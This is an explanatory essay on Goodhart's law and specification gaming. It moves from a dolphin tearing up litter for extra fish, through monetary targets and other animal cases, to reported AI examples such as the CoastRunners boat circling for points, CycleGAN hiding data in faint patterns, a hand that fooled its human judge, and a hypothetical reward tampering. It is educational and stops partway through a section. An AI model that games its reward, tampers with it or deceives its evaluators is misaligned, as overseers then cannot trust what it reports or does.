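# Goodhart's law and specification gaming, from a dolphin paid in fish to AI agents

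## Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that learned it would get fish for bringing litter to its handler. It began keeping litter in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces, each of which earned it another fish. This is specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended goal, which here was a clean pool.

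The intended goal is what a designer or trainer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Such goals are often hard to measure, so people substitute a measurable quantity, called a proxy, such as pieces of litter for a clean pool or test scores for learning. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people or systems come under pressure to raise it. The law came from monetary policy in the 1970s and the study of specification gaming came from machine learning, but both concern the gap between a proxy and the intended goal. An imperfect proxy can be used for years without much harm, but problems start when a person or system searches hard for ways to raise it.

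### Training on a reward

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour by training on data. In the usual arrangement, as Rudner and Toner describe it, a designer writes an objective function, a formula that scores how well the model performs, and the training process gradually adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and those followed by higher reward become more likely. The formula is then called a reward function, and it assigns a number to what the system does. Training produces a policy, the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Nobody writes the policy by hand, and the designer influences it only through the reward function and the situations used in training.

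For some tasks that is not a serious obstacle. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives chess as a case where a designer can write down exactly what the player values: 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for everything else. A player cares about the queen only as far as it helps win the game, so the queen needs no separate reward. Most tasks are harder because there may be infinitely many situations to score, and nobody has the time or knowledge to put a value on each.

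A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task also slows learning, because early attempts may never earn it. Designers therefore use shaping, as animal trainers do, which means rewarding steps towards a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, that these extra rewards can change which policy scores best.

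A toy problem in Van Roy's lecture notes shows how a proxy reward can fail with only three states. The ordinary state gives a reward of 0, a stepping stone gives −1 for every step spent on it, and the goal gives a large reward. The system has to cross the stepping stone to reach the goal, then returns to the ordinary state, where it usually waits a long time before it can set off again. Under the true reward, the best policy is to keep making the trip. But suppose the designer sees the stepping stone as progress and gives it a small positive reward, one twentieth of the reward for the goal. If, for example, the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps, a full trip takes 102 steps and earns 21 on the proxy, about 0.2 a step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1 a step. The policy that scores highest on the proxy therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and gets a true reward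 of −1 a step, the worst result possible in this problem.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for whatever scores highest on the proxy. In the toy problem, even a weak search would find the bad policy. In richer settings the loophole may be intricate, so the strength of the search matters a lot. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm might find such a loophole, while a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer meant.

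Designers who cannot write a formula for the reward can try to learn one from people. Human judges compare two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one, and a separate model, called the reward model, is trained to predict their choices reasonably well. Its predictions then serve as the reward for training another model. The reward model is still a proxy, because it stands in for human judgements, which themselves stand in for the goal. The program, model or person that decides whether a task counts as done is called the grader.

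### What the designer wants, writes and gets

In a policy brief published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in December 2021, Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of the task that fully matches the designer's wishes. Their example is a robot that must move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system. For the mug, this could be a formula that encourages the robot to keep a certain distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe when the system runs in the real world.

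That formula uses distance from other objects as a proxy for avoiding breakage, but a robot could keep well clear of everything on the table and still set the mug down hard enough to crack it. A designer could add a term for force, and perhaps another for spills after the first accident with a full mug. Rudner and Toner doubt that such patches can be relied on to make the proxy match what the designer wants, because complicated wishes are hard to express in simple equations and systems in use meet situations that nobody foresaw. Still, good-enough proxies are easy to find for many of the tasks on which machine learning has advanced most. Predicting the next word of a text, for instance, has turned out to be a powerful, if imperfect, proxy for answering sensibly.

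The same scheme applies to people in an office, without any machine involved. Senior managers want employees to understand a topic better, which is the ideal. They require everyone to attend a training session once a year, which is the design. Employees attend the session but mostly ignore it.

The scheme is useful mainly for locating faults. If the design differs from the ideal, the designer has asked for the wrong thing, and a system that follows the design exactly will still produce the wrong result. Specification gaming is a fault of this kind. If the behaviour differs from the design, the system has failed to do what the designer asked.

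### From a monetary target to a general law

Goodhart encountered the problem in central banking. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and in *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) described the experience as troublesome and at times unhappy. The chapter reprints a paper from 1975, the year he stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He recalls the episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a blogger on central banking reposted without giving its source.

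Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly. They hoped to manage the quantity of money instead. Economists count money in several ways, known as monetary aggregates, and each country naturally chose the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart allowed that the oil shock and the boom and bust in property would have loosened them somewhat in any case. What he found remarkable was that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the very aggregates that central banks had picked as targets. (Part of that pattern could be luck. An aggregate chosen because it has looked the most stable up to the date of choosing will probably look worse afterwards, target or no target.)

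Goodhart stated the lesson as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The remark was half-joking, and by his own account it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Years later, in an interview for the book *Tickbox*, he said he was better known for this throwaway line than for what may be hundreds of more serious articles. Radix UK's *Big data*, by the same writer as *Tickbox*, quotes this comment.

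Goodhart offered an explanation of why the law holds as often as it does. People subject to a control have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. That is also the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships found in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Goodhart added that the authorities have motives too. Once they have announced a target, they want to claim success, so they may change their own conduct or ignore it when those they regulate manipulate the figures.

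The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view, possibly earlier, through evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and the paper came out in Dartmouth College's occasional series in December 1976. Campbell's law is that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the social process it is meant to monitor.

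Campbell's clearest case came from schools in Texarkana, which paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. When this came out, they appealed to the letter of the specification, arguing that the parties had defined the goal as higher scores on that one test. Campbell also drew on studies of Soviet industry, where a nail factory judged by weight would make only the largest nails and one judged by the number of items only the smallest. He took these cases seriously but called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, and much of it was second-hand. It shows that such distortions occur, but not how common they are.

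The wording most people now know came later still. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, recast Goodhart's law as a rule about every measure that becomes a target, and linked it to the modern practice of holding people to account by numbers. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took up the idea in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, where she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's open scholarship glossary entry, *Goodhart’s Law*, notes that she was writing about examination performance. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another.

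Goodhart and Strathern made different claims. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity, a relationship between two quantities in past data, tends to collapse when an authority relies on it for control. The measure itself can stay perfectly accurate. Statisticians might count the money supply as well as ever, but the count would no longer be much of a guide to inflation. Strathern wrote about any measure, left out the "tend to", and claimed that the measure itself stops being good. Her version is much broader and, read literally, too strong. Winning remains a good measure of success at chess however hard the players try to win, because the measure and the goal coincide. A proxy may also lose only part of its value under pressure. Neither version specifies how much value is lost or when, and later authors have split the law into four variants according to how the link between proxy and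 goal breaks.

Neither of them was writing about machines. Unlike the contractors in Texarkana, who understood the test and had money at stake, a training process has no understanding and no stake in the result. But it selects for whatever raises the number, and in the toy problem above that was enough to produce the same effect.

### Gaming, hacking and tampering

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming in the terms used for the dolphin and illustrate it with a robot arm and two Lego blocks. The designers wanted the arm to stack the red block on the blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. They use "specification" to cover the training environment and any shaping rewards as well as the main reward function, so a simulated robot that exploits a bug in its simulator is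 also gaming a specification.

Whether a strange solution counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised human experts. Both were unexpected ways to do well by the specification. They concede that the two types of solution lie on a spectrum and that they have no objective way to tell them apart. A researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can raise a score may even be pleased with the flipped block.

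Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at a reward, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Van Roy explains it with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. His wish was granted exactly as he had worded it, and he lost his food, water and daughter. Van Roy also cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, before the term existed, that people who set a machine to work without being able to interfere had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted.

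Reward tampering is changing the reward, or the mechanism that computes it, instead of doing the task. It is possible because, as Krakovna and colleagues stress, every specification exists physically, as a file on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head. They imagine a traffic management system that is supposed to satisfy its users. Instead of giving good directions, it could nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach, which changes the preferences it is supposed to serve. In a more extreme case, a very advanced system could take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value.

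A hypothetical example may help distinguish these from other failures. A library wants its books on the right shelves, and it trains a robot with a reward for every scan of a book at a shelf. If the robot scans one book forty times, it is hacking the reward. If it writes a higher figure into the scan log, it is tampering. If it drops most of the books and scans hardly any, it is merely incompetent, and its low reward correctly reflects its poor work. More training would probably help the incompetent robot, but it would make the reward-hacking robot better at scanning.

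Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained with a correct reward pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Suppose the library fixes its reward so that the robot earns points only for putting a book on its proper shelf, but all the history books happen to have red covers. The robot learns to sort by colour and earns full marks. In a second library, where covers come in every colour, it puts each red book under history, quickly and neatly. The reward rule was correct throughout and would give the robot a poor score in the second library. The boundary with specification gaming is not always sharp. Krakovna and colleagues use a broad definition that counts the training environment as part of the specification, and one could fairly object that a library with colour-coded history books was a bad place to train a robot to shelve by subject.

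## The dolphin and other trained animals

Rudner and Toner mention the litter dolphin in one sentence of their brief, to show that specification gaming is not unique to machines. The only source they cite is a 2003 newspaper article. No scientific record of the case has turned up, so for now it is an anecdote. They don't say how often the dolphin tore the paper, for how long, or whether anyone saw how the habit began.

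Futility Closet's *Tursiops Economicus* (2022) retells a similar but more detailed story from a 2011 book by the psychologist Diana Reiss. In the 1970s Jim Mullen, a trainer at Marine World in Redwood City, California, gave his dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought him at the end of the day. In the summer of 1978 a dolphin named Spock kept bringing him pieces of brown paper. Mullen grew suspicious and sent an assistant to look through the pool windows. The assistant saw that Spock was tearing pieces off a paper bag lodged behind an inlet pipe, one for each fish. On one trip the whole bag came loose, and Spock pushed it back behind the pipe, tore off a small piece and took that to Mullen.

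This version has a named trainer, a date and a second witness, which is more than the Mississippi case has. It is still one man's recollection and includes no counts. The two stories may be so similar because dolphins discover the trick easily, or because people have retold one event with a different setting.

### Three ways to pay for litter

Suppose five sheets of paper blow into the pool every day and the trainer gives one fish per item. A dolphin that hands over each sheet whole earns five fish. If it tears each sheet into eight pieces, it earns forty for the same amount of paper, which leaves the pool later because forty trips take longer than five. In general, *n* sheets torn into *k* pieces each earn *nk* fish, but the litter removed is still *n* sheets. The number of items is a good measure of the litter removed as long as dolphins bring in litter as they find it, so that *k* is 1,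 but it fails once a dolphin starts to vary *k*.

So far the trainer has lost little besides thirty-five fish a day. The damage is greater if the trainer has time for only ten exchanges a day. A dolphin that tears its sheets into eighths would then hand over one and a quarter sheets a day and keep three and three quarters. After a week, about 26 sheets would be piled in the corner, and the dolphin would have earned seventy fish instead of the thirty-five it would get for whole sheets. Tearing the sheets in half would have earned the same seventy fish and left the pool clean. But a half and an eighth each earn one fish, and tearing smaller pieces leaves the dolphin with paper to trade on days when no litter blows in.

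The trainer might therefore reward the dolphin by weight, with one fish for every 20 grams. If a sheet weighs 20 grams, five sheets earn five fish whether they are whole or torn, so the dolphin gains nothing by tearing them. But a two-kilogram stone from the bottom of the pool would earn a hundred fish. If the trainer refuses stones, the dolphin still does best by fetching waterlogged wood and leaving the plastic bags, much as the Soviet nail factory judged by weight made only large nails. Yet light plastic may matter more than anything heavy in some pools, such as those at a centre in Sanuki, Japan. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Bottlenose dolphins are doing their part in ocean cleanup* (2024) reports that plastic bags, bottles and packaging drift in there through gaps in the netting, and that staff trained three dolphins to hand over rubbish after one of them fell ill from swallowing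 some.

Under a third rule, the dolphin gets five fish at the end of the day if the trainer sees no litter from the poolside. Tearing and stones now earn nothing. But the dolphin can still earn all five fish by wedging the five sheets behind the inlet pipe, which takes less carrying than removing them. An inspection from below, like the one that caught Spock, would prevent this but take up an assistant's time every day.

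Even if there were no loopholes, a dolphin rewarded at the end of the day would probably learn very little. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) cites a 1948 experiment in which a half-second delay between an action and its reward could be enough to prevent most learning. Trainers get round such delays by blowing a whistle at the moment of the right action and bringing the fish afterwards. But someone then has to decide which action to whistle for, and choosing "handing over a piece of litter" brings back the rule that Spock exploited. A reward for the state of the pool is closer to the intended goal, but it is much harder to learn from.

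### Did the dolphin plan it?

"He knew what he was doing, I'm sure," Mullen told Reiss about Spock. She thought that pushing the bag back looked deliberate, but said it was a tough call whether Spock meant to deceive.

Reinforcement alone might account for most of what the two stories describe. Paper tears easily, so a dolphin tugging at a stuck sheet will eventually tear off a scrap. It gets a whole fish for the scrap and can get more for the rest of the sheet, so it becomes more likely to tear paper next time. Reinforcement could also explain Spock's behavior with the bag. An animal without hands can probably tear a bag more easily when a pipe holds it in place than when it floats loose, and Spock could have learned this on earlier trips.

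In *Can Dolphins Plan their Behavior?*, Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory (2010) define planning as the ability to represent and use causal knowledge to create solutions to problems. They warn that behaviour which looks planned may come from instinct, a lucky discovery, or trial and error. To rule these out, a researcher needs a full record of the animal's experience with the problem, starting from its first attempt. Neither litter story includes such a record. In an aquarium, researchers can give an animal a new problem and record everything it tries.

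In one task at Epcot in Florida, two male bottlenose dolphins each had to drop four weights into an apparatus to release a fish. They had learned the task by watching human divers, who always carried one weight at a time. When the researchers put the weights far enough from the apparatus to make separate trips a nuisance, both dolphins soon began carrying several at once. Each worked alone, so neither could have learned this from the other.

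In another task, a dolphin had one weight and three boxes, each of which gave one fish when the weight went in. Two of the boxes had no bottom, so the weight fell through and the dolphin could use it again. The third, which was clearly marked, kept the weight. The dolphin got one fish if it chose the marked box first, two if it chose it second, and all three only if it left it until last. Choosing at random would average two fish a trial. Both dolphins quickly learned to leave the marked box until last.

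The four-weight result is the better evidence of planning, because the dolphins had never carried two weights together or seen anyone do so. In the box task they had to learn that the marked box kept the weight, and an animal that learns quickly from a few serious mistakes would end up doing the same thing without planning. There were only two dolphins, and the statistics are in an earlier article, not in the paper itself. The experiments make it quite possible that a dolphin could plan a trick like Spock's, but they don't show whether Spock did.

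A killer whale's finished trick shows little about how the whale learned it. Kuczaj and colleagues describe captive whales that put out bits of fish to lure gulls, then caught the birds and used them as toys. All the whales studied had watched another whale do it. Some then learned it by laborious trial and error. Others seemed to plan their first attempts from what they had seen, and succeeded much sooner. A visitor a month later would have seen both groups baiting gulls in much the same way.

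The whales were also giving up food to play, so it is less clear what a dolphin wants when it hands over litter. Kuczaj and colleagues doubt that fish was the main motive even in their own experiments. The two dolphins got their full daily ration however they performed, and the fish they earned in the tests were a tiny part of it. Carrying the four weights one by one would have earned them the same fish in the end. The researchers suspect that the animals enjoyed the puzzles and took the fish mostly as a sign they had succeeded.

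Kuczaj and Xitco had already made a more general case for this in *It Takes More Than Fish* (2002). Marine mammal trainers, unlike many older laboratories, do not usually keep their animals hungry. Over six months, trainers taught a young killer whale its show and health-care routines without using food in the sessions. They rewarded it with rubs, toys and their own company, and it learned as fast as other whales. In one experiment, thirsty rats licked a water tube and ignored a running wheel, while rats that were not thirsty licked the tube only to unlock the wheel.

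More recent evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins*, Yeater, Dudzinski and colleagues (2024) tested twelve dolphins in Honduras that had learned to respond to a hand signal with something different each time. The dolphins kept trying after unrewarded errors, and the researchers took this as a sign that the task was rewarding in itself. But as Kuczaj and Xitco point out, animals also tend to persist when they are used to being rewarded only some of the time, so persistence alone does not rule out an interest in fish.

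We can only guess that the litter dolphin wanted more fish. Tearing five sheets into eighths would also give it forty meetings with the trainer instead of five, and it may have enjoyed tearing paper. The behaviour counts as gaming in each case, but a trainer who misjudges the motive may choose the wrong remedy. For example, smaller fish would do little to discourage a dolphin that wanted more contact with the trainer.

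### A horse, some chimpanzees and a raccoon

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, is a much better documented case. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof and got food when he was right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him by varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans did well when the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, and badly otherwise. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly made tiny movements when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw them.

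Von Osten wanted a horse that could calculate, but the proxy he rewarded was the right number of taps. Hans supplied the taps without doing any sums, which is specification gaming whether or not he meant to fool anyone. The case is much stronger than the dolphin stories because Pfungst deliberately separated the proxy from the goal. If Hans could add, it should not have mattered whether the questioner knew the answer. A comparable test for Spock would have been to reward him by weight for a week and see whether he stopped tearing.

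Chimpanzees found another way to get more reward. Kuczaj and Xitco describe experiments from the 1930s in which chimpanzees worked for tokens they could later exchange for food. They worked as readily for tokens as for food, even when they had to wait to exchange them. When chimpanzees that lived together received tokens, some begged for tokens and some stole them. In a separate experiment from 1958, a chimpanzee had to press a key 125 times to earn each token, so a stolen one would have saved it that work. It had to collect fifty tokens, which took 6,250 presses, before it could trade them for one food reward.

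If a token is supposed to stand for work done, theft breaks that link, because the slot accepts stolen tokens as well as earned ones. Stealing moves tokens from one chimpanzee to another without changing the total, whereas a dolphin can keep tearing a sheet of paper to make more items. Kuczaj and Xitco mention the thefts in half a sentence and give no numbers, so the case shows little beyond the fact that stealing happened.

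In 1961, Keller and Marian Breland reported trying to train a raccoon to pick up two coins and put them in a container to get food. The raccoon became less and less willing to let go of the coins, and instead rubbed them together, as raccoons like to do with food. This was not gaming, though it looks similar, because the raccoon went without its reward. The Brelands called the behaviour instinctive drift, meaning that trained behaviour slides towards what the animal naturally does when it forages. Kuczaj and Xitco explain that the raccoon had come to associate the coins with food so strongly that, in their view, it treated them as food.

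Rubbing the coins was a failure of training, but it wasn't gaming, because it lost the reward instead of raising it. In a later experiment, rats had to drop a metal ball into a slot to get food, and many pawed and gnawed the ball instead. The longer they had gone without food, the more they did this. If the rats had been exploiting a loophole to get more food, hunger should have made them better at getting it. The two problems also have different remedies. A trainer can stop a dolphin from tearing paper by changing what earns a fish. The Brelands' rule already rewarded the right behavior, and they would have done better to choose an object that the raccoon was less inclined to treat as food.

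### Paying only for something new

The dolphin trainer Karen Pryor worked with a rule that changed every time an animal satisfied it. At Sea Life Park in Hawaii in the 1960s, she and her colleagues wanted to show audiences how training begins, so they needed a new behaviour at each show. *Creative Dolphins*, Pryor's first-person account, describes how a rough-toothed dolphin named Malia waited for a cue that did not come and slapped her tail in annoyance. The trainer blew the whistle and threw her a fish. Malia slapped her tail again and got nothing. About a minute later she turned upside down and glided round the tank with her tail in the air, and the trainer gave her a fish. Over the following weeks she leapt upside down, swam like a corkscrew, and drew looping lines in the silt with the tip of her fin.

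Pryor and two colleagues then repeated the procedure under observation with Hou, a younger dolphin with no experience of experiments, and published the results in 1969. Three observers, one of them underwater behind glass, decided together what counted as new. Pryor and Chase describe slow progress. Early on, Hou performed the same loop of leaps and circles 25 times in twelve and a half minutes without a reward, then stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool. The trainers sometimes had to reward old behaviour to keep her going. On the sixteenth day she suddenly produced a somersaulting flip, which she repeated 44 times, and three other movements that nobody had seen before. Training ended after 33 sessions because Hou's behaviour had become so complex that the trainers struggled to tell her movements apart and describe them.

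A trainer who works like this stops rewarding whatever earned the reward last time, so in principle no trick works for long. This suits a trainer who wants variety. It would be useless for collecting litter, where the trainer wants the same job done every day and would have to judge each new trick against a fixed goal. The method also depends on judges who can keep up, and in Hou's case the judges, rather than the dolphin, reached their limit.

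Hou may not have learned a rule about novelty. In *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, Holth (2012) argues that the original report leaves it questionable whether the trainers reinforced novelty itself. Animals vary their behaviour more when rewards stop, as Pryor and Chase acknowledge. Hou's trainers withheld fish for most of what she did, and that alone could have produced some of the variety.

Later dolphins showed that an animal can satisfy a demand for variety with small changes and little effort. *The “Creative Dolphin” Revisited* (Kuczaj and Eskelinen, 2014) describes three dolphins in Florida, Alfonz, Kimbit and Leo, that were trained to respond to a signal with anything they had not yet done in that session. After about seventy training sessions, each dolphin failed at the first chance to vary its behaviour in only three of roughly fifty trials. But roughly a fifth of the time they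 kept the same opening and changed only what followed, so that a whistle with a wave of the fin became a whistle with a slow sink, and then a whistle with a roll onto the back. Alfonz often added something to what he had just done, and sometimes the dolphins performed the same parts in a different order. Alfonz and Kimbit also tended to begin with behaviours that took little energy, such as making a sound while floating still. Leo was more likely to leap, and he once performed 24 different behaviours without a repeat.

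The reshuffling was not gaming, because Kuczaj and Eskelinen did not ask for originality. They describe the task as a test of memory more than of creativity. A dolphin that reshuffles three movements has remembered what it did, which is all the task required. If they had wanted invention, reshuffling would have been a loophole. They did close a different loophole during training, when they stopped rewarding a dolphin that started every session with the same routine.

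Pryor and Chase describe a 1997 experiment in which a computer analysed budgerigars' calls and delivered food when a call was sufficiently different from up to three previous ones. Most of the birds altered and recombined calls they already had, but one pecked the wall of the chamber, and the computer accepted the noise as a new call. Pryor and Chase reasonably welcome this as a sign of real novelty, but an experimenter who wanted new calls would have to count it as gaming.

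### What carries over to AI

Rudner and Toner compare the litter dolphin to a simulated boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race, and they remark that machines, like people and animals, respond to the incentives they are given. The animal evidence offers limited support for this. Specification gaming does not require language, ill will or any idea of what the trainer wants. Controlled tests of Clever Hans established this, and the litter stories are consistent with it.

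These cases do not show how often animals game rewards, because people retell the story of the dolphin that tore up the paper and not the stories of dolphins that handed in whole sheets. They also do not show that cleverer animals game more. Nobody has run the same reward scheme on quick and slow learners and compared the results, and the budgerigar that pecked the wall was presumably not very clever.

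The analogy is weakest in the nature of the reward. A dolphin loses interest in fish once it is full, so at some point the tearing would stop. A reward function has no such limit unless the designer writes one in, so training can keep favouring a policy that scores 400 over one that scores 40. A simple simulated agent also need not want its reward or even have access to it, so the question of whether a dolphin is after fish, play or company has no obvious counterpart for such an agent.

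Animals also bring their own habits to training, as the raccoon did with its coins. An agent that starts from random parameters has no foraging instinct to drift back to, so we can learn little about it from the raccoon. The case of language models is less clear, because they pick up many habits from human writing before anyone trains them on a reward.

Machines are much easier to study than animals in one respect, because a researcher can train the same simulated agent a hundred times, change a single term in the reward, and record every action from the first attempt. Kuczaj and colleagues wanted this kind of history for their dolphins, and nobody has one for Spock.

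## Reported cases in simulated agents

Most of the famous evidence about simulated agents is still anecdotal. These anecdotes are better evidence than the stories about dolphins paid in fish for litter, because the person telling them usually built the agent, knows its reward, and can replay what happened. Most of them appear in three collections.

### Where the cases come from

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from digital evolution, a field in which a computer repeatedly copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes and keeps the copies that do best. Engineers write a fitness function that scores each copy, as a reward function would. The organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The accounts are firsthand because everyone behind a chosen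 submission became a co-author. Some don't involve gaming, and describe valid solutions that nobody expected or digital organisms that behave like living ones.

Most stories of this kind had circulated only by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers tend to treat a program that exploits a bug as a nuisance. The researchers fix the bug, start again, and by convention report only the final, successful experiment.

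Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the DeepMind post on specification gaming, started a public list of 30 examples in April 2018. She merged several existing lists, let anyone submit a case through an online form, and kept those she judged to be clear hacks rather than just odd or poor solutions. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60. The list is longer than the other two collections, but its cases were checked less thoroughly. When it had about 50 entries, Krakovna estimated that she had spent some ten hours on it in all, which is too little time to reinvestigate the cases.

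The newest collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), presents 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts, some with extra details from the people who wrote them. The collection extends the record from digital evolution to reinforcement learning, image generation and language models. It mostly leaves out tests designed to find out whether a model would deceive or blackmail someone, and concentrates on surprises that came up while researchers were working on something else. That makes it better evidence that gaming can arise when nobody is trying to provoke it.

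The collections are not independent. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna all co-wrote the 2026 paper, and Krakovna drew on Lehman's anecdotes for her list. A story that appears in several collections is still only one piece of evidence.

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two overlapping categories, flawed rewards and leaky environments. When the reward is flawed, the agent stays within the rules and scores well, but the score does not reflect the goal. In a leaky environment, the reward may be sensible, but a bug or a missing rule lets the agent collect it without meeting the challenge. Designers usually repair a flawed reward by changing what earns points, and they repair a leaky environment by fixing the bug or adding the rule. The boundary between the categories is fuzzy because a task consists of both a reward and an environment.

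### Flawed rewards

One of the earliest cases in reinforcement learning involved a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), so an untrained agent moving at random would almost never reach it. They therefore added a shaping reward for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not penalise the agent for riding away from the goal, and it rode in circles near the start.

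Suppose an agent gets one point for every metre it gains on a goal 1,000 metres away, and rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres. On one half of each lap it gets 60 metres closer and earns 60 points, and on the other half it gets 60 metres further away and loses no points. After 17 laps it has 1,020 points, while riding straight to the goal would have earned 1,000. Unless the reward for arriving is very large, an agent that keeps circling will eventually score more. Deducting one point for every metre lost would make each lap worth zero. This is the idea behind potential-based shaping, and *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that lack this property.

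In the 1990s, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot stayed next to the ball and vibrated, touching it as often as it could. A player dribbling upfield might touch the ball once or twice a second, so a robot vibrating against it collects more touches without going anywhere. The story was first published as a personal communication, in a few sentences of another team's paper, and details such as the number of training runs are missing.

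The boat that Rudner and Toner compared to the litter dolphin comes from CoastRunners, a racing game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. The researchers wanted the agent to finish ahead of the other boats, but they rewarded it with the game's score, which included points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

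That figure compares only scores, and the human players were presumably trying to win the race. They might have scored more if someone had told them to ignore the race. The result also depended on the layout of the course. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have gone round in circles if there had been no lagoon or if the targets had been elsewhere, so nobody could have found the flaw by reading the scoring rules alone.

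In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles between teams of units, the designers wanted their agents to defeat the enemy but rewarded any damage to an enemy's health or shields. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, recalls that the agents spared Protoss units they could have destroyed, waited for the shields to recover, and attacked them again. If a unit has 50 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it at once earns 100 points, but removing its shield ten times earns 500 and leaves the unit alive to be attacked again.

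Peter Whidden wanted an agent playing *Pokémon Red* to explore the game's world, so he rewarded it whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from every screen it had seen before. This got the agent out of its first room and into the starting town, where it stopped in front of some moving water, flowers and passers-by. The animations kept producing new images, so the agent could earn rewards more easily by staying there than by going to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

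In the bicycle, boat, battle and flower cases, the designer rewarded a sign of progress that the agent could produce repeatedly without making progress. The torn paper in the dolphin's pool was the same kind of sign.

In 2017, a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one flipped the red block over instead. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, but only when it was not touching the block. If the blocks are equally tall, that face is one block's height above the table whether the red block is stacked properly or turned upside down on the table. Flipping therefore earned about as much as stacking, and the arm presumably settled on it because it is much easier than picking up the block and placing it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and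 its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

Petr Krcah made a nearly identical mistake while breeding simulated creatures to jump. At first he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7, but evolution occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored each creature by how high it could raise the block that had started lowest. Scores rose almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw a long pole with a few heavy blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. As in the Lego task, the designer measured the height of the part that started at the bottom, and the system raised that part by turning the whole object over.

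An image-generation case suggests that a system can game its objective without trial and error in an environment. CycleGAN is a pair of networks that learns to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and training rewards it when the final photograph matches the original. A street map leaves out most of a photograph's detail, so an ordinary map would not hold enough information to rebuild the original. In 2017 Casey Chu and colleagues found that the network had hidden the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. In one example, black dots on a white roof did not show on the map, where the roof was plain grey, but reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

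Having a human judge does not always prevent specification gaming. A simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover in front of the camera so that it looked to the judge as if it had grasped the object.

### Leaky environments

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of simulated blocks that walked, swam and jumped. He wanted them to invent ways of moving across the ground, so he scored them by their average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. The early creatures evolved to be tall and stiff and moved by falling over, and some added a somersault to travel further.

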